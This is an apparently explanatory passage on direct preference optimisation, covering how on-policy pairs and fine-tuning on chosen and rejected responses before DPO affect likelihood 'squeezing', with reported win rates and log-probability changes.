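On-policy pairs change the starting probabilities, which should reduce squeezing. The evidence that they improve output is mixed. In the mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues, only the smaller of the two models clearly did better with on-policy rejected responses. The chosen likelihood can also still fall with on-policy sampling, as it did in the refusal experiment. Developers can reduce this risk by dropping pairs with high CHES scores, or by pairing only responses that clearly differ in quality.

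Ren and Sutherland instead change the starting probabilities of the responses in existing pairs, by fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. They include the rejected response because one that starts out more likely causes less squeezing when DPO pushes it down.

They used ChatGPT to compare the resulting models with ones that had the usual fine-tuning. Before DPO, the models with the extra fine-tuning won 47% of the comparisons, so the extra data had not improved their answers. After four epochs of DPO, they won 69%. Because the extra fine-tuning also weakened the squeezing, it is one of the few remedies with evidence that it changes both likelihoods and output.

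The effect on likelihoods did not appear in every setting. When *Gradient-Gated DPO* tested the extra fine-tuning on Pythia-410M, the chosen log-probability fell by 12.20 during DPO, slightly more than the 11.90 drop without the extra fine-tuning. When the gate based on the least likely tokens was added, the chosen log-probability rose by 1.15. With the gate based on the whole response, it still fell by 5.42 because that gate hardly activated.
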